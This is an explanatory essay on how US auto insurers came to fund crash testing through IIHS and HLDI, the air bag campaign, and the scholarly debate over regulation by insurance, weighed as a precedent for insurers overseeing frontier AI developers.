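# Insurer-funded crash testing as a precedent for insurers improving AI safety

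## How US auto insurers came to fund vehicle safety research

Auto insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit research body. IIHS crash-tests new cars and publishes a grade for each model, from good to poor. An affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), pools insurers' claims records and publishes the losses for each make and model. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, buyers look at the grades and carmakers design with the tests in mind.

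Some writers and insurers now want the industry to do something similar for artificial intelligence. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks whether insurers could act as private regulators of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm. How much the car precedent can support depends on what the auto insurers did and in what order, and retellings often simplify that history.

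### What a motor insurer pays for

An American car insurance policy combines several kinds of coverage. Liability coverage pays other people when the policyholder injures them or damages their property. Collision coverage pays for damage to the policyholder's own car after a crash, and comprehensive coverage pays after theft, fire or hail. Medical payments coverage and personal injury protection pay to treat the people in the policyholder's car, whoever caused the crash. A weak bumper or a rigid steering column can therefore cost insurers money under several types of coverage at once.

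The insurer has to name its price before it knows what the year will bring. It starts from expected claims, which are the frequency of claims multiplied by their average cost. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 5 of every 100 cars of some model produce a claim each year, and that the average claim costs $6,000. Expected claims are then 0.05 × $6,000 = $300 per car. Actuaries commonly get from there to a premium with this formula:

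premium = (L + F) / (1 − V − Q)

Suppose an insurer expects $300 in claims per car and spends a fixed $30 running each policy. If commissions and taxes take 15% of the premium and the insurer wants 5% as profit, the premium is $330 / 0.80, or about $413. If a redesign of the car cut the average claim by a tenth, expected claims would drop to $270 and the premium to $375.

Insurers profit from safer cars, but not for very long. Writers for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, point out that once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer gains from every loss that doesn't happen. By renewal, though, rival insurers have seen the same drop in claims, and competition should pass most of the saving on to the customer.

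Insurance also creates moral hazard, which Trout defines as the reduced incentive to take care when risk passes to an insurer. For example, a driver whose insurer will pay for a dented door has slightly less reason to park carefully. Insurers counter this by setting deductibles (the first part of each loss, which the customer pays), basing prices on each customer's record, and refusing claims from people who break the policy's terms. Trout also lists two tools of a different kind: funding safety research and lobbying for stricter rules.

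Those last two matter a great deal for cars, because the auto insurer's customer is the driver. The manufacturer makes design decisions, such as where to put the fuel tank, but is not a party to the policy. Deductibles don't affect it, and higher premiums affect it only if buyers notice how much its models cost to insure.

Insurers do have one legal route to the carmaker. After paying a claim, an insurer can take over its customer's right to sue whoever was responsible for the loss. This is called subrogation, or a recovery action. Insurers usually pursue the other driver (in practice, the other driver's insurer), but they can pursue the manufacturer if a defective part caused the loss. A recovery action comes after the damage and covers one loss at a time, so insurers needed another way to change the design of future cars.

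### Why insurers stopped blaming the driver

For the first half of the twentieth century, few people working on road safety pushed for safer cars. *Safety Sells* (Albaum 2005), a history of the air bag, describes a network of police officers, driving teachers and safety associations who believed that drivers caused almost every accident and that vehicles were already as safe as their makers could make them. Albaum acknowledges not being neutral, having been an officer of an insurer that campaigned for air bags, served on the IIHS board for eighteen years and received IIHS support for the book. But the book includes criticism of insurers, recounting that the lawyer Ralph Nader, in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), counted the auto insurance industry among the supporters of the status quo. *Access to Health Care as an Incentive for Healthy Behavior* (Wiley 2014) likewise describes insurers as initially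 siding with carmakers, promoting driver education and traffic laws over design standards.

Doctors and injury researchers made the opposing case. Hugh DeHaven had survived a plane crash in the First World War and wanted to know how. By 1942 he had concluded that the human body can briefly withstand a force of 200 times gravity if the force acts across the body's long axis, and that the structure of a plane or car could therefore determine who survived a crash. His work led to a crash injury project at Cornell's medical school, which helped the Indiana State Police design a system for collecting crash data. The resulting 1952 report linked most fatal rural crashes to occupants being thrown from the car. Most of those who died inside had struck the doors, the steering assembly or the windshield.

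In the late 1950s, William Haddon Jr., a public health physician in New York State's health department, developed a theory from such findings. An injury requires a transfer of energy to the body. In a car crash, that transfer happens when the occupant hits the inside of the vehicle, which Haddon and a colleague, James Goddard, called the second collision. The driver may well be to blame for the first collision, but the car's design affects how badly the second one injures the occupant, so designers can reduce injuries even if people drive no better. Haddon also borrowed a rule of thumb from disease control, that measures that work without people's cooperation do more good than measures that depend on it. Pasteurising milk protects people without any effort on their part, whereas a seat belt protects only those who fasten it.

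According to Wiley, the injury epidemiologists convinced insurers that better vehicle design would improve safety more, and save more money, than driver education. This put insurers at odds with carmakers. Albaum writes that insurers began to see federal safety rules as a way to slow the rise in premiums in the late 1960s. The two explanations are compatible, because evidence that a design change would prevent injuries is most valuable to whoever pays for those injuries.

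Insurers did not lead the movement in either account. In 1966, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which required the federal government to set safety standards for new cars. Albaum traces the Act to medical and engineering research, a few senators and Nader. In Albaum's account, General Motors also helped unintentionally, by hiring private detectives to investigate Nader and then having to apologise before a Senate subcommittee.

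Liberty Mutual was the one early exception among the insurers. Between 1951 and 1961 it paid for its chief engineer, Frank Crandell, to develop cars whose occupants could survive a crash at 40 to 50 mph. Crandell's team built two prototypes, Survival Car I and Survival Car II, from production models. Carmakers ignored them or laughed at them, and a single insurer had no way to make manufacturers copy even a good prototype. Insurers then stayed out of vehicle design for about a decade.

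Ford, which did have the means, also struggled. It built its 1956 marketing around safety features such as stronger door latches, with padded dashboards and seat belts as options. Chevrolet outsold it heavily in the early part of the model year, and many in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell. But some Ford executives thought sales would have been even worse without the campaign, and demand for the belts had far exceeded Ford's plans. A better explanation is that nobody was publishing the information buyers needed to compare cars. A Senate committee reported in 1966 that the individual buyer "is incapable of evaluating the comparative safety of competing model cars".

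### From grant-giver to laboratory

Three insurance associations, together representing more than 500 auto insurers and 80% of the market, founded IIHS in 1959 to fund universities and other organisations working on highway safety. Sharing the cost made sense because safer cars lower claims for every company that insures them, so an insurer that paid for the research alone would be subsidising its competitors.

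In 1968 the institute's board voted to turn it into a research organisation, and in 1969 Haddon, who had been the country's first car safety regulator, became its president. President Johnson had chosen him in 1966 to run the new federal safety agency, later renamed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). He issued the first federal car safety standards before the Nixon administration asked for his resignation in February 1969. According to IIHS's fiftieth-anniversary account, the insurers also told the institute to start collecting data on crashes and repair costs. Thomas Morrill of State Farm, one of the large auto insurers, welcomed Haddon by remarking on the value of having unbiased scientific data to contribute.

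Repair costs partly explain why the new institute first tested bumpers in low-speed impacts. Crashes at walking pace rarely hurt anyone, but they produce a steady stream of collision claims. Bumper damage also fell outside the 1966 Act. The government's draft had listed reducing property damage among the Act's aims, but Albaum reports that the carmakers apparently got that removed. IIHS credits its own tests with bringing about the first federal bumper standard. It may overstate its own influence, but the claim is plausible, given that Congress passed a separate law late in 1972 to promote bumper standards and give buyers better information about vehicle losses.

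The insurers set up HLDI that same year as an affiliate of IIHS to gather claims records and publish them by model, which no single company could do well using only its own customers' claims. HLDI now collects data from companies that hold over 85% of the US market for private passenger vehicle insurance. IIHS opened its crash laboratory, the Vehicle Research Center in rural Virginia, twenty years later, in 1992. In 1995, 36 years after its founding, IIHS started the ratings most people know it for, which cover crashworthiness, or how well a car protects its occupants in a crash.

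Insurers still fund IIHS and HLDI. Member companies have contributed a total of $600 million, not adjusted for inflation, according to *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026). If that covers the whole period since 1959, it averages about $9 million a year, which is small for an industry of this size. Contributions were presumably much lower at the start and much higher recently, since a laboratory expansion completed in 2015 cost $30 million.

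Insurance executives also take part in governance. Albaum sat on the board while working for an insurer, and the chairman in 2009, Gregory Ostergren, came from American National Property and Casualty. Researchers have mostly handled day-to-day management. David Harkey, president of both institutes since 2018, previously directed the University of North Carolina's highway safety research centre, and the two presidents before him, Brian O'Neill and Adrian Lund, had risen through the IIHS staff. IIHS calls itself independent. It is not independent of the insurers that fund its tests, but those insurers don't make the cars, and they lose money when people get hurt in them.

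### Who tested first

The US government began crash-test ratings before insurers did, though some writing on AI insurance says that insurers tested cars first and the government followed. The first federal safety standards took effect in 1968. In 1978, NHTSA began a programme of crash tests for consumers, the New Car Assessment Program, with a head-on crash across the full width of the car. IIHS published its first ratings in 1995. The government also tested side impacts first, starting with 1997 models, and IIHS introduced its own side test in 2003. Schumacher and colleagues, who work at IIHS, give this same chronology and describe their programme as an attempt to get improvements beyond what federal standards and tests required.

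The claim is better supported on narrower problems. The bumper tests preceded the first federal bumper standard. In the 1970s, IIHS crash tests showed car fuel systems rupturing and catching fire in rear impacts, and new federal rules on fuel leaks followed. Later tests showed that the Jeep CJ rolled over easily, and the government then required rollover warnings on some vehicles. In each case, the insurers' institute identified a hazard that federal rules had missed or handled weakly, filmed or measured it, and left it to the government to impose requirements.

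The insurers' ratings also built on federal rules. By 1995 every new car already had to meet minimum standards, and the government had been publishing crash results for most of two decades, so IIHS could add a harder test to these. This complicates using the history as evidence that insurers can substitute for a regulator, because the regulator came first and the insurers' best-known researcher had previously run it.

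### The air bag campaign

The air bag is the clearest case of insurers pressing for a legal requirement. It was also close to Haddon's ideal device, since it protects people who have done nothing to protect themselves. The inventor John Hetrick filed a patent for one in 1952, and a parts supplier, Eaton, Yale and Towne, demonstrated a system to federal officials in 1968. About a fifth of motorists wore their lap belts at the time. In 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed to require "passive restraints", meaning any device that protects occupants without their having to do anything.

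Insurers were slow to get involved. When the government sought comments on a detailed version of the rule in the summer of 1970, Allstate was the only auto insurer to respond, and it asked for only one air bag, on the front passenger's side, in the first year. Albaum notes that Haddon filed no comment either, although IIHS had let federal officials speak at its symposium and was covering the subject in its newsletter.

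The carmakers organised sooner. General Motors had been working hard on air bags and at one point offered to make them standard by its 1975 models. Ford, an early developer, turned against the rule. In April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca complained to President Nixon, and Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman later testified that the president had told him to get the regulations stopped. That October the department postponed the requirement until August 1975. In the meantime carmakers could fit an interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. The public hated it, and in 1974 Congress barred any standard that relied on it.

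Secretary of Transportation William Coleman then suspended the passive-restraint rule in 1976 because he feared public resistance. His successor, Brock Adams, reinstated it in 1977, to take effect with large cars in the 1982 model year. NHTSA estimated that passive restraints would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, Secretary Andrew Lewis reopened the question, citing the car industry's economic troubles, and NHTSA rescinded the rule. By this time, IIHS had crash-tested air bags, and a congressional committee had watched selected footage of the tests. State Farm and the National Association of Independent Insurers challenged the rescission in court.

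The case reached the Supreme Court, where Justice White wrote the main opinion in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Ins. Co* (1983). NHTSA said that in 1977 it had expected carmakers to meet the rule with air bags in 60% of new cars and automatic seat belts in the rest. By 1981 they were planning automatic belts for about 99%, and owners could unhook most of these belts and leave them unhooked. NHTSA therefore argued that the rule's benefits might be tiny, while its cost would still be around $1 billion.

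All nine justices faulted this reasoning. If detachable belts were the problem, the obvious response was to stop accepting them or to require air bags, which NHTSA still considered effective. The agency had not discussed an air-bags-only rule at all. Five justices also faulted its reasoning about the belts, because it had not considered that inertia favours the use of automatic belts. A driver has to fasten a manual belt on every trip, but an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until somebody detaches it again.

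IIHS describes the decision as a ruling in favour of insurers' efforts to get air bags into cars, which overstates what State Farm won. The Court held that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily and sent the matter back for further consideration, but it did not order air bags. Four justices, writing separately, said the agency could still drop the whole standard if it gave a rational explanation.

In 1984 another Secretary of Transportation, Elizabeth Dole, issued a compromise. The new standard would phase in passive restraints over four years from September 1986, according to a Justice Department brief, and Nader observed in *Air Bag Decision* that only 10% of cars had to comply in the first year. The requirement would bind only if the states failed to pass seat belt laws covering two-thirds of the population, as *The Air Bag/Seat Belt Controversy* explains. The standard never specified air bags, but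 they prevailed over automatic belts because customers thought them safer. By the early 1990s driver air bags had become a selling point, which surprised an industry that had resisted them for two decades. Albaum takes the episode as a sign that regulation and markets are not simple opposites, but cautions that a single case can't establish a general rule.

Insurers had a financial stake in air bags. A writer for the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), a free-market group, remarked that air bags would save them millions of dollars in claims. *Auto Insurers and the Air Bag*, a 1994 article by the economists Kneuper and Yandle, is about the industry's stake; SafetyLit, a bibliography of injury research, lists it under the *Journal of Risk and Insurance*. The net saving is hard to judge. Fewer injuries mean smaller liability and medical claims, but replacing a deployed air bag is expensive,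 which raises collision claims, and competition passes part of any saving on to customers at renewal. Insurers' self-interest doesn't weaken the precedent, because the arrangement depends on it. The arrangement would stop working if the cheapest outcome for insurers were no longer the safest one for the people in the car.

The campaign had underestimated the danger of the air bags themselves. At a public meeting in 1969, General Motors had described a test in which an inflating bag threw back a dummy the size of a six-year-old with lethal force. As passenger air bags became common, they harmed children and small adults. Carmakers then joined insurers and safety groups to urge parents to restrain children in the back seat and to develop standards for gentler bags.

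## The dispute over whether insurers reduce harm

Crash tests and the air bag campaign are common examples in a longer debate about how insurance affects safety. American courts were once unsure whether people could legally insure themselves against the consequences of their own negligence. A 1909 decision of the Missouri Supreme Court established that they could, as Hanson and Logue recount in *The First-Party Insurance Externality* (1990). The Soviet Union banned liability insurance. People in both countries worried that those who don't pay for the harm they cause will cause more of it. But an insured defendant is more likely to be able to pay the victim, which is why the law also favours liability insurance, according to Abraham in *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention*.

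Supporters of "regulation by insurance" think that insurance sometimes reduces harm rather than increasing it. Trout argues that, despite moral hazard, buying insurance can reduce harm below the level that liability, market pressure and self-interest would produce without it.

The dispute is over whether insurers reduce harm below what it would be without insurance. Nobody disputes that insurance spreads risk, but replacing a possible ruinous loss with a steady premium doesn't prevent crashes. There is also little doubt that insurers can limit the moral hazard they create, but that may only partly offset the added harm. Suppose a hypothetical uninsured factory causes $100,000 of expected harm a year. The owner buys insurance and becomes less careful, and expected harm rises to $120,000. The insurer then adds a deductible and sends an inspector, which brings it down to $105,000. These measures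 help, but the factory is still more dangerous than it was before it was insured.

A figure above $100,000 wouldn't prove that the factory should go uninsured. Hanson and Logue note that economists defend liability insurance even where it causes more accidents, because buyers value relief from risk. That defence assumes victims receive full compensation, which Hanson and Logue consider unrealistic.

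### The case for insurers as regulators

Logue later became a leading advocate of the opposite view. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), he and Ben-Shahar argue that insurance can reduce moral hazard as well as create it, and that insurers sometimes regulate behaviour better than governments do. Their argument is mostly about information. A government agency inspects a small sample of what it regulates, and its staff don't earn more for getting the rules right. A court hears only what the two sides choose to present. An insurer has claims records from many customers, and it loses money if it misjudges those customers.

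Competition is supposed to turn that knowledge into safety. Suppose an insurer discovers that a $100 precaution cuts a customer's expected claims by $300. It can require the precaution and take $200 off the premium, which leaves the customer and the insurer each $100 better off. An insurer that hasn't noticed the precaution can't match the price. Insurers can also give customers more choice than a regulator would. A building code either requires sprinklers or doesn't, but an insurer can offer a discount for them and let each owner decide whether they're worth the cost.

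In a shorter version of the article for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue use the example of Lojack, a transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. It also discourages theft in general because thieves can't easily tell which cars have one, so part of the benefit goes to neighbours who never bought it. Car owners therefore buy too few. An insurer that covers many cars in the same area captures more of the benefit, and insurers often take 20% off the premium for owners who install the device.

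Ben-Shahar and Logue don't think insurers are always the better regulators, and they acknowledge that the profit motive is not a cure-all. But they rely on a faulty history of crash testing. NHTSA began rating cars 17 years before IIHS, yet their Cato article says that IIHS rated cars long before NHTSA and that the industry has published safety ratings for more than 50 years. Trout repeats the mistaken order of events, citing Ben-Shahar and Logue. The mistake matters because the Cato article goes on to suggest that the government could probably leave most car safety ratings to the insurance industry.

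### What car insurers do about safety

In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff (2013) sort insurers' regulatory activities into seven kinds and examine how insurers use them in several fields, including cars.

| Activity | How it could reduce harm | What Baker and Swedloff found in car insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based pricing | Safer customers pay less | Prices vary with the car, mileage, accident record and safety features; little research measures the effect on accidents |
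| Underwriting (deciding whom to insure, and at what price) | The insurer's questions draw attention to hazards | Applicants probably learn little about safety |
| Contract design | Deductibles and limits leave part of the loss with the customer | Liability coverage has no deductible, and drivers almost never pay victims out of their own pockets |
| Claims management | The insurer controls the defence and learns how losses happen | Insurers have complete control over most claims |
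| Loss prevention services | The insurer advises each customer | No tailored advice, only general appeals about seat belts, teenage drivers and the like |
| Research and education | The findings also help people the insurer doesn't cover | Deep involvement |
| Engagement with regulators | Lobbying can turn a good precaution into a legal requirement | Lobbying at all relevant levels of government |

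Baker and Swedloff conclude that car insurers' most significant efforts to prevent losses are those in the last two rows of the table. This fits IIHS's history, since testing and lobbying are the activities that can influence a carmaker.

Some of the evidence behind the table is weak. No one had systematically studied car insurers as regulators, so Baker and Swedloff relied on other research, insurers' websites and, at one point, their own experience of receiving safety tips by post after buying their policies. They may have underestimated the effect of pricing on safety. Trout cites a 2021 study of US drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, but the volunteers also became 30% safer once they were monitored.

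Insurers ought to be good at giving tailored advice. Baker and Swedloff point out that an insurer pays for a covered loss whether its advice was good or bad, whereas an accountant whose advice turns out badly pays only if the client can prove negligence. But customers don't always want the advice. An executive in directors' and officers' insurance, which covers company leaders against lawsuits, told researchers about a client that sent back a detailed set of recommendations because it didn't want them in its files. A written warning can be awkward evidence if shareholders later sue.

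Insurers also have little reason to prevent losses that their policies exclude. Baker and Swedloff give the example of gun violence. Home insurance doesn't cover intentional harm, and many policies exclude injuries that arise from crime. Insurers therefore seldom pay the victims of shootings, and they apparently do nothing to prevent gun injuries except at gun clubs.

### The free-rider problem

Abraham and another legal scholar, Daniel Schwarcz, replied to this line of thinking in 2022, calling it the "regulation thesis". As Avraham and Porat summarise it in *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023), their argument begins with the point that insurance exists to compensate people for losses and so encourages them to take risks, because prevention can cost them more than it saves them once they have coverage.

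Abraham and Schwarcz also question whether some of the usual tools count as regulation. They see a deductible as an absence of insurance. Trout finds this misleading, because even a small deductible can change behaviour a good deal. That may be so, but someone with no insurance bears the whole loss, and it's hard to see why bearing only the first $500 would make anyone more careful than bearing all of it. In the factory example, a deductible could bring harm back down towards $100,000 but not below it.

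To get below that level, insurers have to add something policyholders wouldn't otherwise have, such as research or expert inspection. Competition, which Ben-Shahar and Logue count on, discourages insurers from doing this. If an insurer pays to make a trucking company safer, a rival can offer the company a lower premium the following year without having paid for the improvement. The company might also decide it no longer needs as much insurance.

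Research that benefits everybody is even harder to fund. Suppose a $20 million research programme would cut claims across the industry by $100 million. An insurer with a tenth of the market would save $10 million, so it would lose money if it funded the research by itself. Every insurer would prefer that others paid. If they all split the cost by market share, the same company would pay $2 million and save $10 million.

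Auto insurers did roughly that when they set up IIHS. Trout says they succeeded because three major insurers with 80% of the market were relatively easy to coordinate. But the three founders were trade associations that together represented more than 500 insurers. The industry therefore overcame a much harder coordination problem than Trout describes, with the help of existing organisations. Trout does add that such cooperation is the exception among insurers.

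In theory, a monopoly would also solve the problem. Hofmann (2007), in *Internalizing externalities of loss prevention through insurance monopoly*, models a market in which each person's precautions affect other people's risks. People take too few precautions because they ignore the benefit to everyone else. A single insurer covering all of them gains from the whole benefit, and it can set premiums that lead to the socially best amount of prevention. Trout cites work on public housing insurance in Switzerland as some evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in reducing losses.

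Avraham and Porat report that Abraham and Schwarcz found evidence that insurance has a net negative effect on loss prevention. Abraham and Schwarcz still accept that specialised insurers can do better, and Trout offers American Nuclear Insurers as an example. It covers only the nuclear power industry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and bases premiums partly on the findings. The disagreement is therefore more about how often insurers reduce harm than about whether they ever can.

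### Whether car insurance makes driving more dangerous

Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, tested for moral hazard among American drivers. They used changes in insurance law, because places where many drivers are insured also differ from places where few are in wealth, traffic and much else. Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, 22 states had done so by 1975, and 45 had by 1997. Each law pushed some drivers to buy insurance they would otherwise have gone without.

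Cohen and Dehejia used compulsory insurance laws as an instrument to study how insurance affects traffic deaths, with data for all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. They estimated that the laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers and that this reduction increased deaths. The method assumes that the laws affected deaths only by changing who had insurance. That probably isn't quite true, because Cohen and Dehejia expect people who keep driving uninsured to take more care once it's illegal. That extra care would have reduced deaths, so the study would understate the harm from insurance.

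Cohen and Dehejia also studied no-fault laws, under which injured people claim mainly from their own insurer and have less right to sue the driver who hit them. States that adopted these laws generally made insurance compulsory at the same time, and earlier research hadn't separated the effects of the two changes. Cohen and Dehejia estimated that limiting lawsuits raised traffic deaths by about 6%.

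The no-fault result fits Ben-Shahar and Logue's later theoretical argument that no-fault weakens insurers as regulators, because an insurer that pays only for its own customer's injuries has no reason to charge more for a heavy vehicle that endangers everyone else. But the 6% figure is far from settled. Of the studies that Cohen and Dehejia review, some find more deaths under no-fault, one finds fewer and others find no significant change. Trout cites a later review by the research organisation RAND and reads this literature as offering no conclusive evidence that accident rates are higher in no-fault states.

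Baker and Swedloff doubt that liability insurance makes drivers careless. A serious crash is nearly as likely to hurt the insured driver as anyone else, and fear of a lawsuit adds little to the fear of death. Many drivers also have so few assets that nobody would bother to sue them if they had no insurance. This reasoning is plausible, but Baker and Swedloff don't measure the effect. Cohen and Dehejia considered the point about drivers' fear for their own safety, and their results went against it. However, they also mention an earlier study by Derrig and colleagues that found no significant effect of compulsory insurance on death rates. The evidence for some moral hazard among drivers is reasonable but not overwhelming.

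None of this shows whether crash testing worked. Carmakers sell much the same models nationwide, so a safer design reaches every state at about the same time, and a comparison between states would mostly miss its effect. Insurance could make drivers a little more reckless while insurer-funded research made their crashes easier to survive.

### Whether insurers want less risk

Avraham and Porat worry less about moral hazard among customers than about insurers, who they think often shift losses when they appear to be reducing them. An insurer saves as much by finding a reason not to pay for a $50,000 fire as by preventing it, but only prevention avoids the damage. Liability insurers can also help customers escape lawsuits without making anyone safer. Trout cites research finding that insurers covering workplace discrimination claims mostly coached employers on how to avoid being sued. Trout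 favours clearer and stricter liability, which leaves less room for legal manoeuvring and makes preventing harm the better investment.

Avraham and Porat go further and argue that insurers as a group profit from a certain amount of danger, even though a single insurer wants fewer claims this year. The earlier pricing example shows why. The insurer kept 5% of a $413 premium, or roughly $20.60, as profit. A redesign that cut claims by $30 per car lowered the premium to $375 and the profit to $18.75. The insurer gains the $30 only while customers are still paying the old premium. After that, it earns almost $2 a year less per car than before.

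Avraham and Porat set limits on this argument. If risks get too high, some people stop buying insurance or give up the activity, and insurers try to prevent disasters that could bankrupt them by hitting many customers at once. Within those limits, Avraham and Porat think insurers would like society to be somewhat riskier than is good for it. In one of their examples, ransom insurance payouts make kidnapping more profitable, and more kidnapping sells more insurance. They say the same of ransomware. They also accuse car insurers of resisting seat belts and autonomous cars.

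The history of car safety gives the sceptics mixed support. Before the mid-1960s, insurers did side with carmakers and blame drivers. In the best-documented episodes since then, insurers have pushed for safety, most notably when State Farm sued to save the passive-restraint rule. Trout lists Abraham and Schwarcz, themselves sceptics, among those who dispute that insurers increase risk on purpose. Trout also cites evidence that ransom insurers in key markets have worked hard to avoid encouraging kidnappers. The long-run incentive that Avraham and Porat describe is real, but rival insurers could act on it only by cooperating against their own short-term interests, so it probably explains neglect of prevention better than it explains sabotage.

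### Trout's test

Both sides have tended to collect examples, and Trout admits doing the same. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* offers a two-step test instead.

Whether insurance can reduce harm depends first on whether something is already making people take too little care. If everyone took the right amount, insurance could only make matters worse. One common reason people take too little care is that they are judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause. For example, a company with $10 million in assets might have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $1 billion disaster. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but bankruptcy caps the company's own expected loss at $10,000. A safety measure that halves the risk is worth $500,000 a year to society but only $5,000 to the company. If the law required the company to insure the full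 $1 billion, and the insurer priced the risk accurately, the same measure would cut the annual premium by about $500,000. The insurance would have to be compulsory because no company would willingly insure against losses it would never have to pay.

Trout lists many such distortions. Competing firms may each avoid paying for safety research that would help the others. Companies may expect a government rescue, or their founders may be overconfident. Managers who expect to stay only a few years have little reason to worry about an accident that might happen once in fifty years.

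The other half of the test is whether insurers would make the effort to correct the problem. Trout thinks this depends on the customer, the risk, the kind of insurer and how much insurers compete. A large policy for one company justifies inspections that thousands of small policies don't. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give a disproportionate share of their attention to policies with limits above roughly $100 million.

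The case that insurers reduce harm is weak for small, frequent accidents that injure a product's own buyers. The market already corrects part of the problem, because buyers can avoid products with a bad reputation and firms learn quickly from frequent accidents. The buyers' own insurers also rarely get involved. Hanson and Logue argue that these insurers mostly don't sort people by the products they use, so someone who buys a dangerous power tool pays no more for health insurance than someone who buys a safe one. They acknowledge that car insurance may be an exception.

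Trout expects more from insurance against catastrophes, especially those that hurt people who aren't the company's customers. A company may do too little to prevent these harms on its own, because the victims can't take their business elsewhere, bankruptcy limits what the company can lose, and a disaster that has never happened is easy to ignore. A catastrophe can also threaten the insurer's own survival, which gives the insurer a reason to examine the risk closely. Trout finds some support in studies of pollution insurance. Insurance seems to have reduced harm from oil spills and leaking storage tanks, but for frequent, minor pollution it seems to have had a weak effect at best and sometimes made things worse.

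However, insurers often refuse to cover new catastrophic risks. They did so with nuclear power in its early days, and affordable terrorism insurance was scarce after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Trout therefore wants governments to require the largest AI developers to carry catastrophe insurance, preferably from a specialised insurer. Trout works for an AI insurance firm that could benefit from this requirement, though the firm did not fund the article. The framework rests mainly on economic theory, and Trout does not estimate how much harm insurers would prevent.

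Crash testing is an awkward example for this argument. Car crashes are frequent, each causes a tiny loss compared with a $100 million catastrophe, and many of the people a weak car fails to protect are its buyers. On Trout's general account, insurers should have had little to contribute. But Trout makes exceptions for a few problems that insurers can solve even in product markets. They can, as IIHS does, vouch for a product's safety more credibly than its maker can and pool money for research that no single manufacturer would pay for.

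The exceptions are reasonable, but they limit what can be concluded from IIHS's success. It supports joint research and public ratings of products. It provides little evidence that an insurer can make a company safer by selling it liability coverage, because the carmakers whose designs IIHS wanted to change were not the insurers' customers. Car insurers could also learn from frequent crashes, which were killing more than 40,000 people a year on American roads when Cohen and Dehejia were writing. An insurer of rare catastrophes would have hardly any losses to study when judging which precautions work.

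## How crash ratings change vehicle design

IIHS bases each crash test on a kind of crash that still kills or injures people in cars that meet legal standards, and carmakers often redesign the models that do badly. The front crash tests are the clearest example.

### From crash records to a grade

According to Jalopnik's *Here's How IIHS Crash Tests Have Evolved Over Almost 30 Years*, the government's frontal test used the full width of the car, but by 1995 research had shown that crashes involving only part of the front were at least as common and caused significant leg injuries. These offset crashes are harder on the car's structure because less of the front end absorbs the energy.

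IIHS's engineers turned this into a repeatable test. A car hits a crushable barrier at 40 mph, with the barrier covering 40% of the car's width on the driver's side. This imitates a head-on crash between two similar cars, each travelling at 40 mph. Every model hits the same barrier at the same speed, so buyers can compare the results. IIHS publishes the procedure, so carmakers can run the test themselves. Schumacher and colleagues explain that some grades come from a carmaker's own test data, which IIHS verifies, or from another model with the same structure.

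Instruments in the dummy record what happens to its head, neck, chest and legs. Engineers also measure intrusion, which is how far the crash pushes parts of the car into the space where people sit. The government's ratings don't include intrusion. IIHS includes it because a dummy has only one size and one seating position, and a real driver might be taller or sit closer to the wheel. Toyota's Grand Highlander, for example, missed a good rating in a front test because IIHS found too much intrusion, even though the dummy readings didn't indicate a higher injury risk.

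IIHS combines the measurements into a grade of good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 1995 fewer than 20% of vehicles did well, according to Collision Repair's *Small Overlap, Big Difference*. By 2012 nearly every new model earned a good grade, and the test no longer helped buyers choose between them.

People were still dying in frontal crashes in those good-rated cars. IIHS investigated how, and in 2012 it added a test for small overlap crashes, in which only the front corner of the car hits another vehicle, a tree or a pole. The speed is again 40 mph, but the barrier is rigid and covers just 25% of the car's width. Most cars have their main crush structures in the middle half of the front end, so the force of a small overlap crash misses them and goes straight into the front wheel, the suspension and the panel in front of the driver's feet.

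Within two years, thirteen carmakers had redesigned models to do better in the small overlap test, according to *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014). They had strengthened the frame around the occupants, put energy-absorbing structures in the fenders, or added parts that catch the barrier and push the car sideways past it. Each solution changes how the car moves during the crash, which makes it harder for the belts and air bags to protect the occupants. By mid-2016 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good grade, according to Automotive Fleet's *IIHS Considers Passenger-Side Crash Testing* (2016).

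### Protection on one side only

The small overlap test hit only the driver's side. To see whether front passengers were equally protected, IIHS ran the test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side grades. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one, the 2016 Hyundai Tucson, did well enough for a good grade. The other six ranged from acceptable to poor.

Some vehicles held up much worse on the passenger side than on the driver's side. On the Toyota RAV4, maximum intrusion was 13 inches greater on the passenger side, and the door came open. On the Nissan Rogue, it was 10 inches greater, and the crash tore off the door hinge pillar, according to Just Auto.

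This is a case of designing to the test, which means improving a product's test result without equally improving what the test is supposed to represent. The best evidence comes from the same study, which also looked at how two of the SUVs, the Honda CR-V and the RAV4, protected the passenger in the older 40% overlap crash. Both did well, and *IIHS finds front passenger gets less crash protection* gives the likely reason, which is that testing programmes in other countries run that crash on the passenger side. Two vehicles are a small sample, but the RAV4 protected its passenger in that crash and failed to in the study's other crash, which nobody had been testing.

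Carmakers that fixed the driver's side first weren't necessarily being cynical, because IIHS had encouraged them to do so if it meant improving more models quickly. This was sensible advice, since every moving car has a driver and many have an empty passenger seat. An inspector looking at the structure could also easily miss the difference between the two sides, which can come from a different material or a few millimetres of thickness. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked the same on both sides but allowed substantially more intrusion on the right.

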